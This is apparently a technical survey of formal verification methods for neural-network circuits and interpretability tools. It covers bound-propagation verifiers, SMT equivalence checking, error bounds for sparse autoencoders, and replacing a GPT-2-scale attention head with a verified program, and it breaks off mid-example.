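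Sharing the input matters because the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each score can be anywhere from 3 to 7, but the two never differ by more than 0.1 on the same image. If a verifier analysed the networks separately, it could only prove that the scores differ by at most 4. With a shared input, it might prove a bound close to 0.1.

Hadad and colleagues also define patching robustness, which keeps the circuit's image fixed and varies the values outside the circuit. In the paired network, the circuit now runs on the original image $x$, and a full copy of the network runs on any image $z$ near $x$. Where the circuit takes input from a component outside it, it uses that component's value on $z$. The circuit's score must stay within $\delta$ of the full network's score on $x$ for every such $z$.

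This test covers every combination of values that a nearby image can produce, not just one replacement such as zero or an average. It doesn't cover values from very different images.

### How α,β-CROWN bounds and splits

Hadad and colleagues give these queries to α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier. It bounds each nonlinear step above and below with straight lines, then uses these lines to calculate a guaranteed range for the output. If the range is too wide to settle the claim, the verifier splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each.

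A small function shows both steps. Take

$$g(x) = 0.1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

and the claim that $g(x) > 0$. The claim is true, since the lowest value of $g$ is 0.1.

The crudest method bounds each ReLU separately. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at least 0 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ is at most 0.5, this gives $g(x) \ge -0.4$, which is too loose to prove the claim. The bound is loose because it combines values that never occur together, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0 only when $x \le 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ is 0.5 only when $x = 1$.

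Straight-line bounds do better because they keep track of $x$. On this interval, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge \alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) \le 0.25(x + 1)$. Therefore

$$g(x) \ge 0.1 + \alpha x - 0.25(x+1) = (\alpha - 0.25)x - 0.15.$$

Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, but some bounds are tighter than others. The right-hand side can fall to −0.9 with $\alpha = 1$ and to −0.4 with $\alpha = 0$. The best choice, $\alpha = 0.25$, gives −0.15. The verifier searches for good values by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting each $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the bound.

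Since −0.15 is still below zero, the verifier splits on whether the first ReLU is active:

- If $x \le 0$, both ReLUs output zero and $g(x) = 0.1$.
- If $x \ge 0$, the first ReLU outputs $x$. On this shorter interval the second is at most $0.5x$, so $g(x) \ge 0.1 + 0.5x \ge 0.1$.

The claim holds in both cases, so one split has completed the proof.

In a deeper network, requiring a ReLU to be active usually restricts a combination of inputs rather than the range of one input. α,β-CROWN adds this requirement to the bound with an adjustable weight, $\beta$. It computes the bounds on a GPU, which makes examining many cases practical. If it runs out of time before proving or disproving the claim, it returns "unknown".

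SMT solvers also split ReLUs into cases, but they accept almost any combination of logical and arithmetic formulas. α,β-CROWN is more specialised and takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The siamese encoding puts a claim about two networks into this form so that α,β-CROWN can check it. Hadad and colleagues' results therefore support using specialised verifiers for continuous claims about circuits, but they are not evidence that a general SMT solver could check the same claims.

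### What certification changes

Hadad and colleagues extracted circuits from four image networks by greedily removing components. Three are classifiers, one each for small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway, so its single output takes the place of the correct class's score. The components are neurons in the digit network and image filters in the others.

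For each batch of three images, they ran the removal procedure twice. The first run removed a component if the circuit's score stayed within $\delta$ of the full network's on the three images themselves. The second removed it only if α,β-CROWN proved that the score stayed within $\delta$ for all images within $\varepsilon$ of the three. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits from the first run also stayed within $\delta$ on the nearby images.

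| Network | Components | Average circuit size, tested / certified | Tested circuits that held nearby | Average time, tested / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

All the certified circuits held, but the procedure guarantees this by never removing a component without a proof. Certification added only about one to three components on average, which is more informative, but it took thousands of times longer.

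The test on three images is a weak baseline. A better one would also run a quick search for bad images near the originals, and keep a component if removing it let the search succeed. This would probably close some of the gap without any proofs, although the experiments can't show how much.

The results also depend heavily on $\varepsilon$. In the digit network, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, 46% of the tested circuits held at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and none did at 0.05. The certified circuits grew from an average of 14.5 neurons to 28.8 over the same range. The larger circuits contain most of the network, so they explain much less about how it works.

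The claim here is about scores, so a circuit can fail without choosing the wrong digit. Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion closer to a decision, which requires the top class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Of the digit circuits found by testing under this criterion, 73% held on all nearby images, compared with 19.2% under the score criterion. Ordinary testing may therefore be more reliable for claims about projected decisions than the main results suggest.

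The patching experiments compared certified circuits with ones found by setting the other components to zero or to their average values.

| Network | Zero-patched circuits that held | Mean-patched circuits that held | Average size, zero / mean / certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 90 min |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 48 min |
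| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 12 min |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 3 min |

Averages were no more reliable than zeros overall. The certified digit circuits are smaller than the zero-patched ones, probably because the patched-in values, unlike zeros, still carry information about the digit, as in the minimality experiments.

The percentages leave out batches where the verifier timed out while checking a zero- or mean-patched circuit. These timeouts removed 1% to 5% of batches in the input experiments, but 12% for MNIST and 31% for CIFAR-10 in the patching experiments. The true share of zero-patched CIFAR-10 circuits that hold could be between about 32% and 63%, depending on the results for the missing circuits.

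### What verifiers can handle

The main public comparison of these tools is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score only if it is right more than 15 times for every mistake. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check.

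α,β-CROWN came first among the seven ranked tools in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT came second. It combines the two approaches by searching through cases like an SMT solver and using bounds on the network's values to rule cases out. Its result suggests that the search methods behind SMT can be competitive for neural networks when the arithmetic part is specialised for them.

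The competition had 25 sets of problems, 16 in the regular track and 9 in the extended one. Their networks range from the small aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used for Reluplex to VGG-16, a large image classifier. The time limits in each set can total at most six hours, whereas Reluplex took days on one property of the aircraft networks.

α,β-CROWN also accepts Transformers, recurrent networks and many activation functions besides ReLU. Accepting an architecture doesn't guarantee an answer, since the bounds can be too loose and the number of cases too large. As with an SMT solver, much depends on how many ReLUs the allowed inputs leave undecided.

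The 2026 competition was due to take place in Lisbon on July 24 and 25, according to VNN-COMP, but its results don't appear to have been published yet.

### Bounding the error of sparse replacements

The same methods can test some of the tools for interpreting language models. An MLP layer is hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train wider networks in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time, and label each feature based on the text that activates it. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual vector at some layer from such features. A transcoder uses them to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input.

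The labels describe the replacement network, so they are useful only if it behaves like the original. Researchers usually test this on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead look for a bound that holds throughout a continuous set of residual vectors $S$. For a sparse autoencoder, the claim is

$$\forall r \in S:\quad \|r - \mathrm{SAE}(r)\|_\infty \le \delta,$$

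so no coordinate of the reconstruction may be wrong by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, the claim compares its output with the MLP layer's. As in the siamese encoding, the verifier analyses both paths as one network with a shared input.

The set $S$ is meant to cover sentences with the same meaning. In principle, one could form the convex hull of the vectors for each word's synonyms, which is the smallest set that contains those vectors and the line segment between any two of its points. This avoids listing every combination of synonyms. In the experiments, Ladner and Althoff apply a simpler version at each layer. They choose a target word, replace words before it with synonyms or have a language model reword the sentence, and record the target word's residual vector for every variant. $S$ is the smallest box that contains these vectors, so each coordinate ranges from its lowest recorded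 value to its highest.

The box contains infinitely many vectors that no sentence produces. A proof over the whole box is therefore stronger than necessary, and a violation is harder to interpret because it may occur at one of these vectors. In one example, the target word is "culture" in a request about growing a laboratory sample. Ladner and Althoff used an attack to find a vector in the box at which all four biology-related features dropped out of the eight strongest. The box was built from harmless changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the attack could select any vector inside it, so the example does not establish that an actual synonym would hide those features.

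Finding the smallest valid $\delta$ exactly is usually impractical, so Ladner and Althoff bound it from both sides. An attack searches the box for a vector with a large error, and the smallest valid $\delta$ can't be below the error it finds. They then use CORA, a verifier that came fourth in VNN-COMP 2025, to try to prove that the error never exceeds some larger value. Repeated queries lower this value as far as CORA can prove. If an attack finds an error of 3 and CORA proves a limit of 5, the smallest valid $\delta$ is between 3 and 5.

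In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features had a median lower bound of 0.055 and a median upper bound of 0.225 when one word was replaced. With complete rewordings, the bounds were 0.187 and 1.935. The larger box makes the bounds less tight, with the upper bound about ten times the lower one, compared with four times for one-word replacements.

In GPT-2, both bounds tend to rise in later layers. The attacks found larger errors there, so the replacements become less accurate within these boxes, and the higher upper bound is not just a result of the verifier losing precision. Transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders, which is unsurprising because they must approximate a computation, not just reconstruct their input.

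Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of errors that the verifier calculates. This reduced the verified upper bound by about 90%. On unchanged text, the average number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, though reconstruction became slightly worse.

Even after this improvement, the guarantee is weak. The median upper bound was still about 50 in a follow-up test with the same settings, while the median box extends only about 0.7 from the original vector in any coordinate. The verifier could also guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the top 20 throughout the box. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself. Its predicted next token changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions, and a faithful replacement should change when GPT-2 does.

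Each of these bounds applies to one layer and a box built from recorded vectors. To extend them to the whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose proving that every possible output from one block's box falls inside the next block's box. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them would make the proofs harder, because looser bounds at one layer lead to a larger set of inputs at the next.

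## Equivalence when the inputs cannot be listed

Running every input can't establish equivalence when the domain is continuous or too large to list, but a solver can still search it. Other methods simplify the problem by proving a property of a smaller network, a minimum accuracy, or a property of a symbolic program. Such a proof may not fully apply to the original circuit.

### Searching for a disagreement

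Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, gave Z3 two trained networks and asked for an input on which they disagree. For a circuit, the two networks would be the circuit and the full model. Eleftheriadis and colleagues consider several kinds of equivalence between networks $f_1$ and $f_2$:

- Strict equivalence requires $f_1(x) = f_2(x)$ for every input.
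- Approximate equivalence requires $\|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\| < \varepsilon$, where the norm can be the largest difference between two scores or the sum of all the differences.
- Argmax equivalence requires both networks to give their highest score to the same output.
- Top-$k$ argsort equivalence requires the $k$ highest-scoring outputs to be the same and in the same order.

Strict equivalence is too strong a requirement for most circuits, because removing components nearly always changes the scores slightly. Argmax equivalence is the special case of agreement between projected decisions in which every output is a candidate.

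Unlike argmax equivalence, approximate equivalence isn't transitive. If three networks give scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, each is within 0.5 of its neighbour, but the first and last are 0.8 apart. A proof of approximate equivalence that goes through an intermediate network therefore has to add up the tolerances.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues first compared networks with exact copies of themselves. Z3 confirmed equivalence for networks with up to 5.6 million parameters, taking about 25 minutes on the largest. They then took a digit classifier with only 7,960 parameters and changed one weight in the copy. Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the scores stayed within the chosen tolerance, but it couldn't settle argmax equivalence in ten minutes. With two weights changed, it couldn't settle any of the claims in that time.

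So network size was not the main difficulty. When the two halves of a query are identical, Z3 can presumably eliminate most of it before searching.

Disagreements between separately trained digit classifiers were easier to find. For four of five pairs, Z3 took less than two minutes to find an image that the two networks classified differently. It ran out of memory on the fifth. But these queries allowed any 28 × 28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1. Nearly all such images look like noise, and there is no particular reason to expect two classifiers to agree on them.

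Z3 proved argmax equivalence for only one pair of separately trained networks. Both were trained to detect whether a string of ten bits contains three 1s in a row. One network had 35 hidden neurons and the other had two layers of 15, and the proof took 182 seconds. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so running both networks on all of them would take a fraction of a second. A solver is worth using here only if the claim also covers input values between 0 and 1.

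The last test did need continuous inputs. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared three versions of a car's steering controller, trained for 30, 35 and 40 passes through the data. The controller has six inputs, including the car's speed and current steering angle. Z3 showed in two seconds that no two versions were strictly equivalent. In ten minutes, it could not decide for any pair whether their outputs always stayed within 0.5 of each other, about a quarter of the output range.

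### Following the difference through the layers

Many equivalence questions concern two networks that are nearly the same, such as a network and a pruned copy with some of its weights removed. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes VeryDiff, a tool that uses this similarity. It calculates a range for the difference between the two networks at every layer, as well as a range for each network's own values.

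For example, let $f_1(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $f_2(x) = 2.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Then $f_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and $f_2$ lies between 0 and 2.1. From these ranges alone, $f_2 - f_1$ could be anything from −2 to 2.1.

To follow the difference instead, we call the two ReLU outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ and rewrite

$$2.1h_2 - 2h_1 = 2(h_2 - h_1) + 0.1h_2.$$

Both ReLUs receive the same input, so $h_2 - h_1 = 0$. Since $h_2$ is between 0 and 1, the outputs differ by at most 0.1. The same rewriting splits the output difference of any linear layer into a part carried forward from the earlier difference and a part that comes from the difference in weights.

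VeryDiff represents these ranges as zonotopes, which are sets described by linear expressions in shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The shared unknowns preserve some information about how different values depend on the same input. A worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates that the difference between two identical networks stays at exactly zero. Separate ranges for the two networks, by contrast, get looser at each layer.

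When checking approximate equivalence, VeryDiff had a median speed-up over other tools of more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5-fold in the ninth. Its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

Difference tracking did not help with argmax equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation is fundamental. They also prove that finding a violation of argmax equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is as hard as ordinary ReLU verification.

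One can see part of the difficulty by trying to get from scores to decisions. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a condition under which a guarantee about a pruned network also holds for the original. Suppose each score differs by at most $\tau$ between the two. In the original, the winning score could then be $\tau$ lower and the runner-up's $\tau$ higher, so

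$$\text{original lead} \ge \text{pruned lead} - 2\tau.$$

If the pruned network's lead is more than $2\tau$, both networks choose the same class. When $\tau = 0.3$, for example, any lead above 0.6 is enough.

If a continuous domain is connected and contains inputs from two classes, the lead is zero somewhere between them. Near that boundary, a tiny difference in scores can change the decision. Two different networks rarely have exactly the same boundary, so argmax equivalence over the whole domain is usually false. Token sequences, however, are separate points, so a circuit can have a clear lead on every one.

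Teuber and colleagues therefore use a weaker claim about inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. With two classes, 90% confidence means that one score exceeds the other by about 2.2, so the decision stays the same as long as neither score differs between the networks by more than about 1.09. For such claims, VeryDiff certified more than four times as many test cases as α,β-CROWN.

A zero-ablated circuit is a pruned network whose remaining weights are unchanged, so difference tracking might also speed up the comparisons that Hadad and colleagues made with their siamese encoding. The speedup would probably be smaller for a circuit that leaves out most of the network, because the difference would no longer be small. VeryDiff works on feed-forward ReLU networks, so a circuit with attention heads would need new rules for bounding the difference.

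### A small network in place of the circuit

Attention heads can make a circuit too hard to encode for a solver. Somani's way round this is to train a small ReLU network to copy the circuit's decisions, then check a program against the copy, called the surrogate. Somani released this method in January 2026 as *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), and applied it to circuits from the sparse Transformers of Gao and colleagues. It has four steps:

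1. Choose a bounded domain $D$, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small alphabet, and record the circuit's decision on each.
2. Train the surrogate $S$ until it matches all of these decisions.
3. Generate candidate programs from templates such as counters, toggles and small state machines.
4. Ask an SMT solver for an input on which a candidate $P$ and the surrogate disagree. If there is none, accept the candidate. Otherwise, discard it and keep the counterexample.

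A successful run gives a chain of two equalities:

$$d(C,x) = d(S,x) = P(x) \quad\text{for all } x \in D.$$

If both hold on the whole domain, the program describes the circuit's decisions exactly.

However, checking the first equality on the whole domain already requires running the circuit on every input. The same loop could compute $P(x)$ and compare it with the circuit directly, without a surrogate or a solver. This is practical for sequences of length ten over four tokens, since there are only about a million of them. The recorded decisions can also be reused to check any number of candidate programs.

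Checking the surrogate $S$ against the circuit only on a sample could extend the method to larger domains, but the solver's proof would no longer apply to the circuit. If $P$ and $S$ agree everywhere, $P$ disagrees with the circuit on exactly the inputs where $S$ does, and the sample may contain none of those inputs.

A random sample can still give an upper bound on how common such inputs are. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses random inputs to test programs meant to explain a network, and calculates a confidence interval for the error rate. If 1,000 random inputs not used to train the surrogate show no mismatch, we can be 95% confident that $S$ and the circuit disagree on less than 0.3% of the domain. For sequences of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 32, that still allows about 3.3 billion disagreements.

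We would get the same 0.3% by testing the program against the circuit on those 1,000 inputs. The surrogate is more useful for finding mistakes, because a solver can search for rare inputs on which $P$ and $S$ disagree. Running the circuit on each one shows whether the program or the surrogate is wrong there.

Somani reports that in both tasks, quote tracking and bracket counting, the proposed program agreed with the circuit-derived behaviour on 100% of the dataset used to choose it. For quote tracking, the solver returned the counterexample mentioned earlier, a double quote between two exclamation marks, encoded as [2, 0, 2]. The surrogate and the original behaviour both chose the single quote on this input, so it is a genuine counterexample to the program.

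The program's answer, a double quote, was the sensible one because it closes the text's only quotation mark, also a double quote. The counterexample therefore reveals a mistake in the circuit's behaviour, which the program was supposed to describe. A researcher who saw only the 100% agreement would have concluded that the circuit tracks quotes correctly.

No program from the restricted set of templates matched the quote behaviour on the whole bounded domain. The search covered only those templates, so a more complicated program might still match. Templates can also be hard to tell apart on a dataset. For example, "use the first quote mark" and "use the last quote mark" give the same answer on every text with only one quote mark.

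For bracket counting, the selected program matched both the original behaviour and the surrogate on every input in the bounded domain. The solver also proved that the program and surrogate were equivalent on that domain. The chain is therefore complete, although comparing the program directly with the original behaviour had already shown that the two were equivalent on that domain.

### Using the mechanism to cover many inputs

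Researchers who understand how a circuit works may be able to prove it correct on a whole group of inputs by checking only a few. Gross and colleagues tried this on their Transformers that find the largest of four numbers. They used 102 proof strategies, including a baseline that ran all 16.8 million inputs. The others used fewer operations but usually guaranteed a lower accuracy.

The models have a single attention head and no MLP layers. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. A direct path that bypasses the head also carries the last number to the output, but it has little effect.

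Take an input and one particular wrong answer. Let $w_i$ be the attention to position $i$ before normalisation, and $a_i$ the amount by which copying the number there favours the right answer over the wrong one. Let $c$ be the effect of the direct path. The score gap is then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i} + c.$$

The weights are positive, so multiplying by their sum doesn't change the sign. The model therefore prefers the right answer exactly when

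$$\sum_i w_i(a_i + c) > 0.$$

This sum has one term per position. Changing any number except the last affects only that number's term, as long as the largest number stays the same.

Suppose the input is (5, 3, 9, 7), and the terms for 9 and 7 add up to 4. The term for 5 is −1.5 and the term for 3 is −0.5. With two 5s, the total would be $4 - 3 = 1$, and with two 3s it would be $4 - 1 = 3$. The input has one of each, so its total is 2, halfway between 1 and 3. If the model is right with two 5s and with two 3s, it must also be right with one of each.

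So the proof needs to consider only one kind of extra number at a time, along with the largest number and the last number. This gives at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations, not counting the arrangements of each. Position slightly affects the terms, so the proof assumes the worst order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
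|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Simplified direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| Simplified direct path with a crude error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the gap grows with the length of the input. Going from four numbers to ten multiplies the number of possible inputs by about 69 billion, but the number of operations in the cubic proof by only about six.

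But the cubic proof doesn't establish equivalence, which would require a guarantee of exactly 100%. Its guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model could be wrong, while the average model is wrong on only about 13,000. The proof counts an input as wrong if any of the simpler inputs used to cover it fails, so it counts some correct answers as wrong.

The sub-cubic proofs go further by never considering all three numbers together. They break the score gap into parts that depend on two numbers each, find the worst case for each part, and add the results:

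$$\min_{x,y,z}\big(f(x,y) + g(y,z)\big) \ge \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z).$$

This bound can be very loose because the two minima may occur at different values of $y$. Suppose $f$ is 10 when $y=0$ and 0 when $y=1$, while $g$ is about 0 when $y=0$ and about 10 when $y=1$. For each $y$, $g$ varies by at most 0.1 with $z$. Then $f+g$ is always close to 10, but adding the two minima gives about −0.1.

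The averaging trick moves the average of $g$ over $z$ into the first part. That part is now about 10 for both values of $y$, and the remainder is at least about −0.1, so the bound rises to about 9.9. In the sub-cubic proofs, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

Small errors are harder to bound when a proof simplifies several matrices. The matrix that determines attention between numbers has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues can find that pattern with much less computation than multiplying out the whole matrix would take, and keeping only that pattern is accurate. It is harder to prove a limit on the error from everything left out. Multiplying out the matrix would show how large this error is, but would take more computation. The proof can instead simplify each of the four matrices that are multiplied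 to produce it, but then it has to assume that their leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy guarantee trivial.

This is a serious problem for larger networks because errors can accumulate through many layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors cancel out in practice. They suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement and estimating typical behavior, but an estimate would not be a proof.

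*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later used the same approach to compare rival explanations of networks that combine elements of mathematical groups, turning each explanation into a proof of minimum accuracy. Its new explanation gives higher guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier ones, which is evidence that it captures more of what the networks do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the MLP layers that Gross and colleagues left out. Earlier work on networks that add numbers and take the remainder had described what these layers output but not how they compute it. The paper explains the computation as numerical integration.

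### Programs for inputs of any length

The proofs above fix the length of the input. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) verifies programs on inputs of every length. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language designed to express computations that Transformers can learn. A C-RASP program can count how often something has occurred so far, compare counts and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not".

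The following program checks whether square brackets match:

$$L := \#(\text{opening}), \qquad R := \#(\text{closing}),$$
$$V := L < R, \qquad A := (\#V = 0) \land (L = R).$$

$L$ and $R$ count the opening and closing brackets so far. $V$ is true at any position where $R > L$. $A$ accepts the text if $V$ is never true and the final counts are equal. For "[]]", the counts after the third bracket are $L=1$ and $R=2$, so the program rejects it.

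Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which each variable has one value per time step. At each step, a count equals its previous value plus 0 or 1. They then use Kind2, a model checker that calls SMT solvers, to check whether a property holds at every step.

Induction can prove a claim about infinitely many input lengths with finitely many queries. Suppose one program counts opening brackets in $L$ and closing brackets in $R$, and accepts when $L = R$. Another keeps a balance $b$, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket, and accepts when $b = 0$. The two programs always agree if $b = L - R$ at every step.

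Before the first bracket, all three numbers are zero, so the equation holds. If it holds at some step, it also holds after the next bracket. An opening bracket changes the two sides to $b+1$ and $(L+1)-R$, which are still equal, and a closing bracket changes them to $b-1$ and $L-(R+1)$, which are also equal. To check this second part, a solver only has to look for three numbers that satisfy the equation and one bracket that breaks it. Since none exist, the programs agree on every possible sequence of brackets.

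To compare two C-RASP programs, Jiang and colleagues give both the same input and check whether their answers match at the end of it. If the answers can differ, Kind2 returns an input on which they do. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all C-RASP programs, so a query may run forever. In practice, the hard part is often finding a property like $b = L - R$ that makes the induction work.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 18 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For each language, they searched for a smaller program equivalent to a given one, using Kind2's counterexamples to guide the search. The procedure succeeded for 15 languages within five minutes. For each success, verification took 10 to 91 seconds in total, over up to 27 rounds.

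Bracket counting suits C-RASP because opening and closing brackets are different symbols. Quote tracking is harder because the same mark opens and closes a quotation. To tell whether a double quotation is still open in a text of any length, a program has to know whether the number of double quotes so far is odd, which C-RASP can't express. But if every text has only one quote mark, a program can check which kind it is.

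These proofs are about the programs, not about trained networks. Jiang and colleagues learn their programs directly from examples, without training or examining a Transformer. One conjecture is that C-RASP captures every formal language that Transformers can learn from short inputs and then handle on longer ones. Even if it is true, we couldn't use it to determine which program a particular Transformer has learned.

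Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to extract a program from a trained Transformer. It first rewrites the Transformer's computation in a related language called D-RASP, then uses circuit discovery to find a small part that is sufficient for the task and removes the rest. The resulting program isn't tied to a particular input length. But the rewriting assumes that LayerNorm can be replaced by a linear operation. A proof about the program would therefore apply to the original Transformer only if one also proved that the replacement and the removal never change the Transformer's answer.

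## A GPT-2-scale circuit verified without solver search

In the July revision of his paper, Somani permanently replaces an attention head with a program. He therefore doesn't have to prove that the program matches the Transformer it describes, and his proof is about a network that actually runs. The drawback is that this network is no longer the one that ordinary training produced.

Gross et al. and Hadad et al. proved their results for small models, which *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) attributes to the difficulty of scaling verification. Somani's model is the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. He first tried to extract a sparse circuit, but the circuits he found kept failing on occasional prompts outside the data used to find them, and an exact circuit for bracket type needed all 144 heads. He therefore built a circuit he could verify for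 quote closing.

### Removing LayerNorm

Somani started from a model he had trained with sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU. It still had 25 LayerNorm steps, two in each layer and one before the output, and each divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input.

This difficulty disappears if the standard deviation is a constant, because subtracting the mean and dividing by a constant is a linear operation that one can multiply into the next layer's weights. Following earlier work on GPT-2, Somani trained the model for another 5,000 steps and phased in constant standard deviations over the first 3,400. The constants rise from about 0.031 in the early layers to 0.303 near the output. He then merged them into the neighbouring weights and checked that the merged model gave the same outputs within set tolerances.

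The table shows what each change cost in loss (average prediction error) on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

| Model | Loss | Increase over the GPT-2 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 3.1340 | |
| Sparsemax, LeakyReLU and LayerNorm | 3.1969 | 0.0629 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, LayerNorm removed | 3.2056 | 0.0716 |
| Sparsemax, LeakyReLU and BandNorm | 3.3300 | 0.1960 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.0087, so the model typically assigns about 0.9% less probability to the correct next token. Using BandNorm instead raised the loss by 0.1331, about 15 times as much. The 0.0087 figure may slightly understate the effect of removing LayerNorm, because the model without it was also trained for 5,000 more steps. Somani mentions the extra training as a possible reason that this model did better than the baseline on a second collection of text.

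### A program in place of an attention head

Somani next replaced attention heads with program heads, which use a fixed rule to determine where to read. For quote closing, the rule might be to read the position of the unmatched quote mark. Rules can include conditions on tokens, positions and distances, combined with "and", "or" and "not".

The head keeps two learned matrices. One, $W_V$, extracts information from the vector at the selected position, and the other, $W_O$, writes the result to the current position. If the rule selects a single position $s$ and the head reads the vector $z_s$ there, its contribution is

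$$h = W_O W_V z_s.$$

The matrices are constants once training is over, so this formula is linear in $z_s$ and contains no products of unknowns.

To accept a program, Somani requires the right decision on every prompt in the domain, but the program doesn't have to read exactly the same positions as the head it replaces. His small models showed an overlap of 0.69 to 0.88 between the positions the programs selected and those the original heads attended to, where 1 means identical sets.

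### Training without creating a bypass

After a program replaces a head, the model usually needs some retraining, which can make the program irrelevant. When Somani retrained the 8,000-parameter model in the ordinary way, it recovered its performance but learned to bypass the program. In one run, the outputs were almost indistinguishable from those the model was trained to match, but it could still perform well without the program, so checking the outputs alone would not have revealed the problem.

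He then changed the training so that each program head mattered individually, but the mechanism moved to a later head. To get circuits that depended on the programs, he had to suppress the program heads separately and together during training, and replace that later head with a program too.

In the GPT-2-sized model, he made only $W_V$ and $W_O$ in the program heads trainable. He froze every other parameter and recorded its hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if the parameter did. Anyone can compare the hashes from before and after training to check that the frozen parameters stayed the same.

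To see why this prevents a new bypass, write $\theta$ for the frozen parameters and $W$ for the trainable ones. Deleting the program heads removes every term that contains $W$, so the model's output now depends only on $x$ and $\theta$. Call this output $N_0(x;\theta)$. Since $\theta$ is the same before and after training,

$$N_0(x;\theta_{\text{after}}) = N_0(x;\theta_{\text{before}}) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

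If the trained model can close a quote without the program heads, it could already do so before this training. This holds for every input, including those outside the declared domain.

For example, let $q$ be 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. Suppose the program adds $wq$ to the score gap and some other route adds $vq$. If $w = 0.1$ and $v = 0$, ordinary training could raise $v$ to 1, and the model would no longer need the program. Freezing $v$ at 0 prevents this, because the gap without the program is then 0 for any value of $w$. But if $v$ was already 0.5, freezing it preserves the other route.

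### Folding one prompt

The finished circuit has three edges. The embedding (the vectors for the prompt's tokens) feeds MLP 0, the first MLP layer. MLP 0 feeds the program head, and the program head feeds the output scores. Somani sets all other contributions to zero.

He verifies this circuit by folding it for one prompt at a time. Take the prompt `print("hello`, and suppose for simplicity that all vectors have just two entries:

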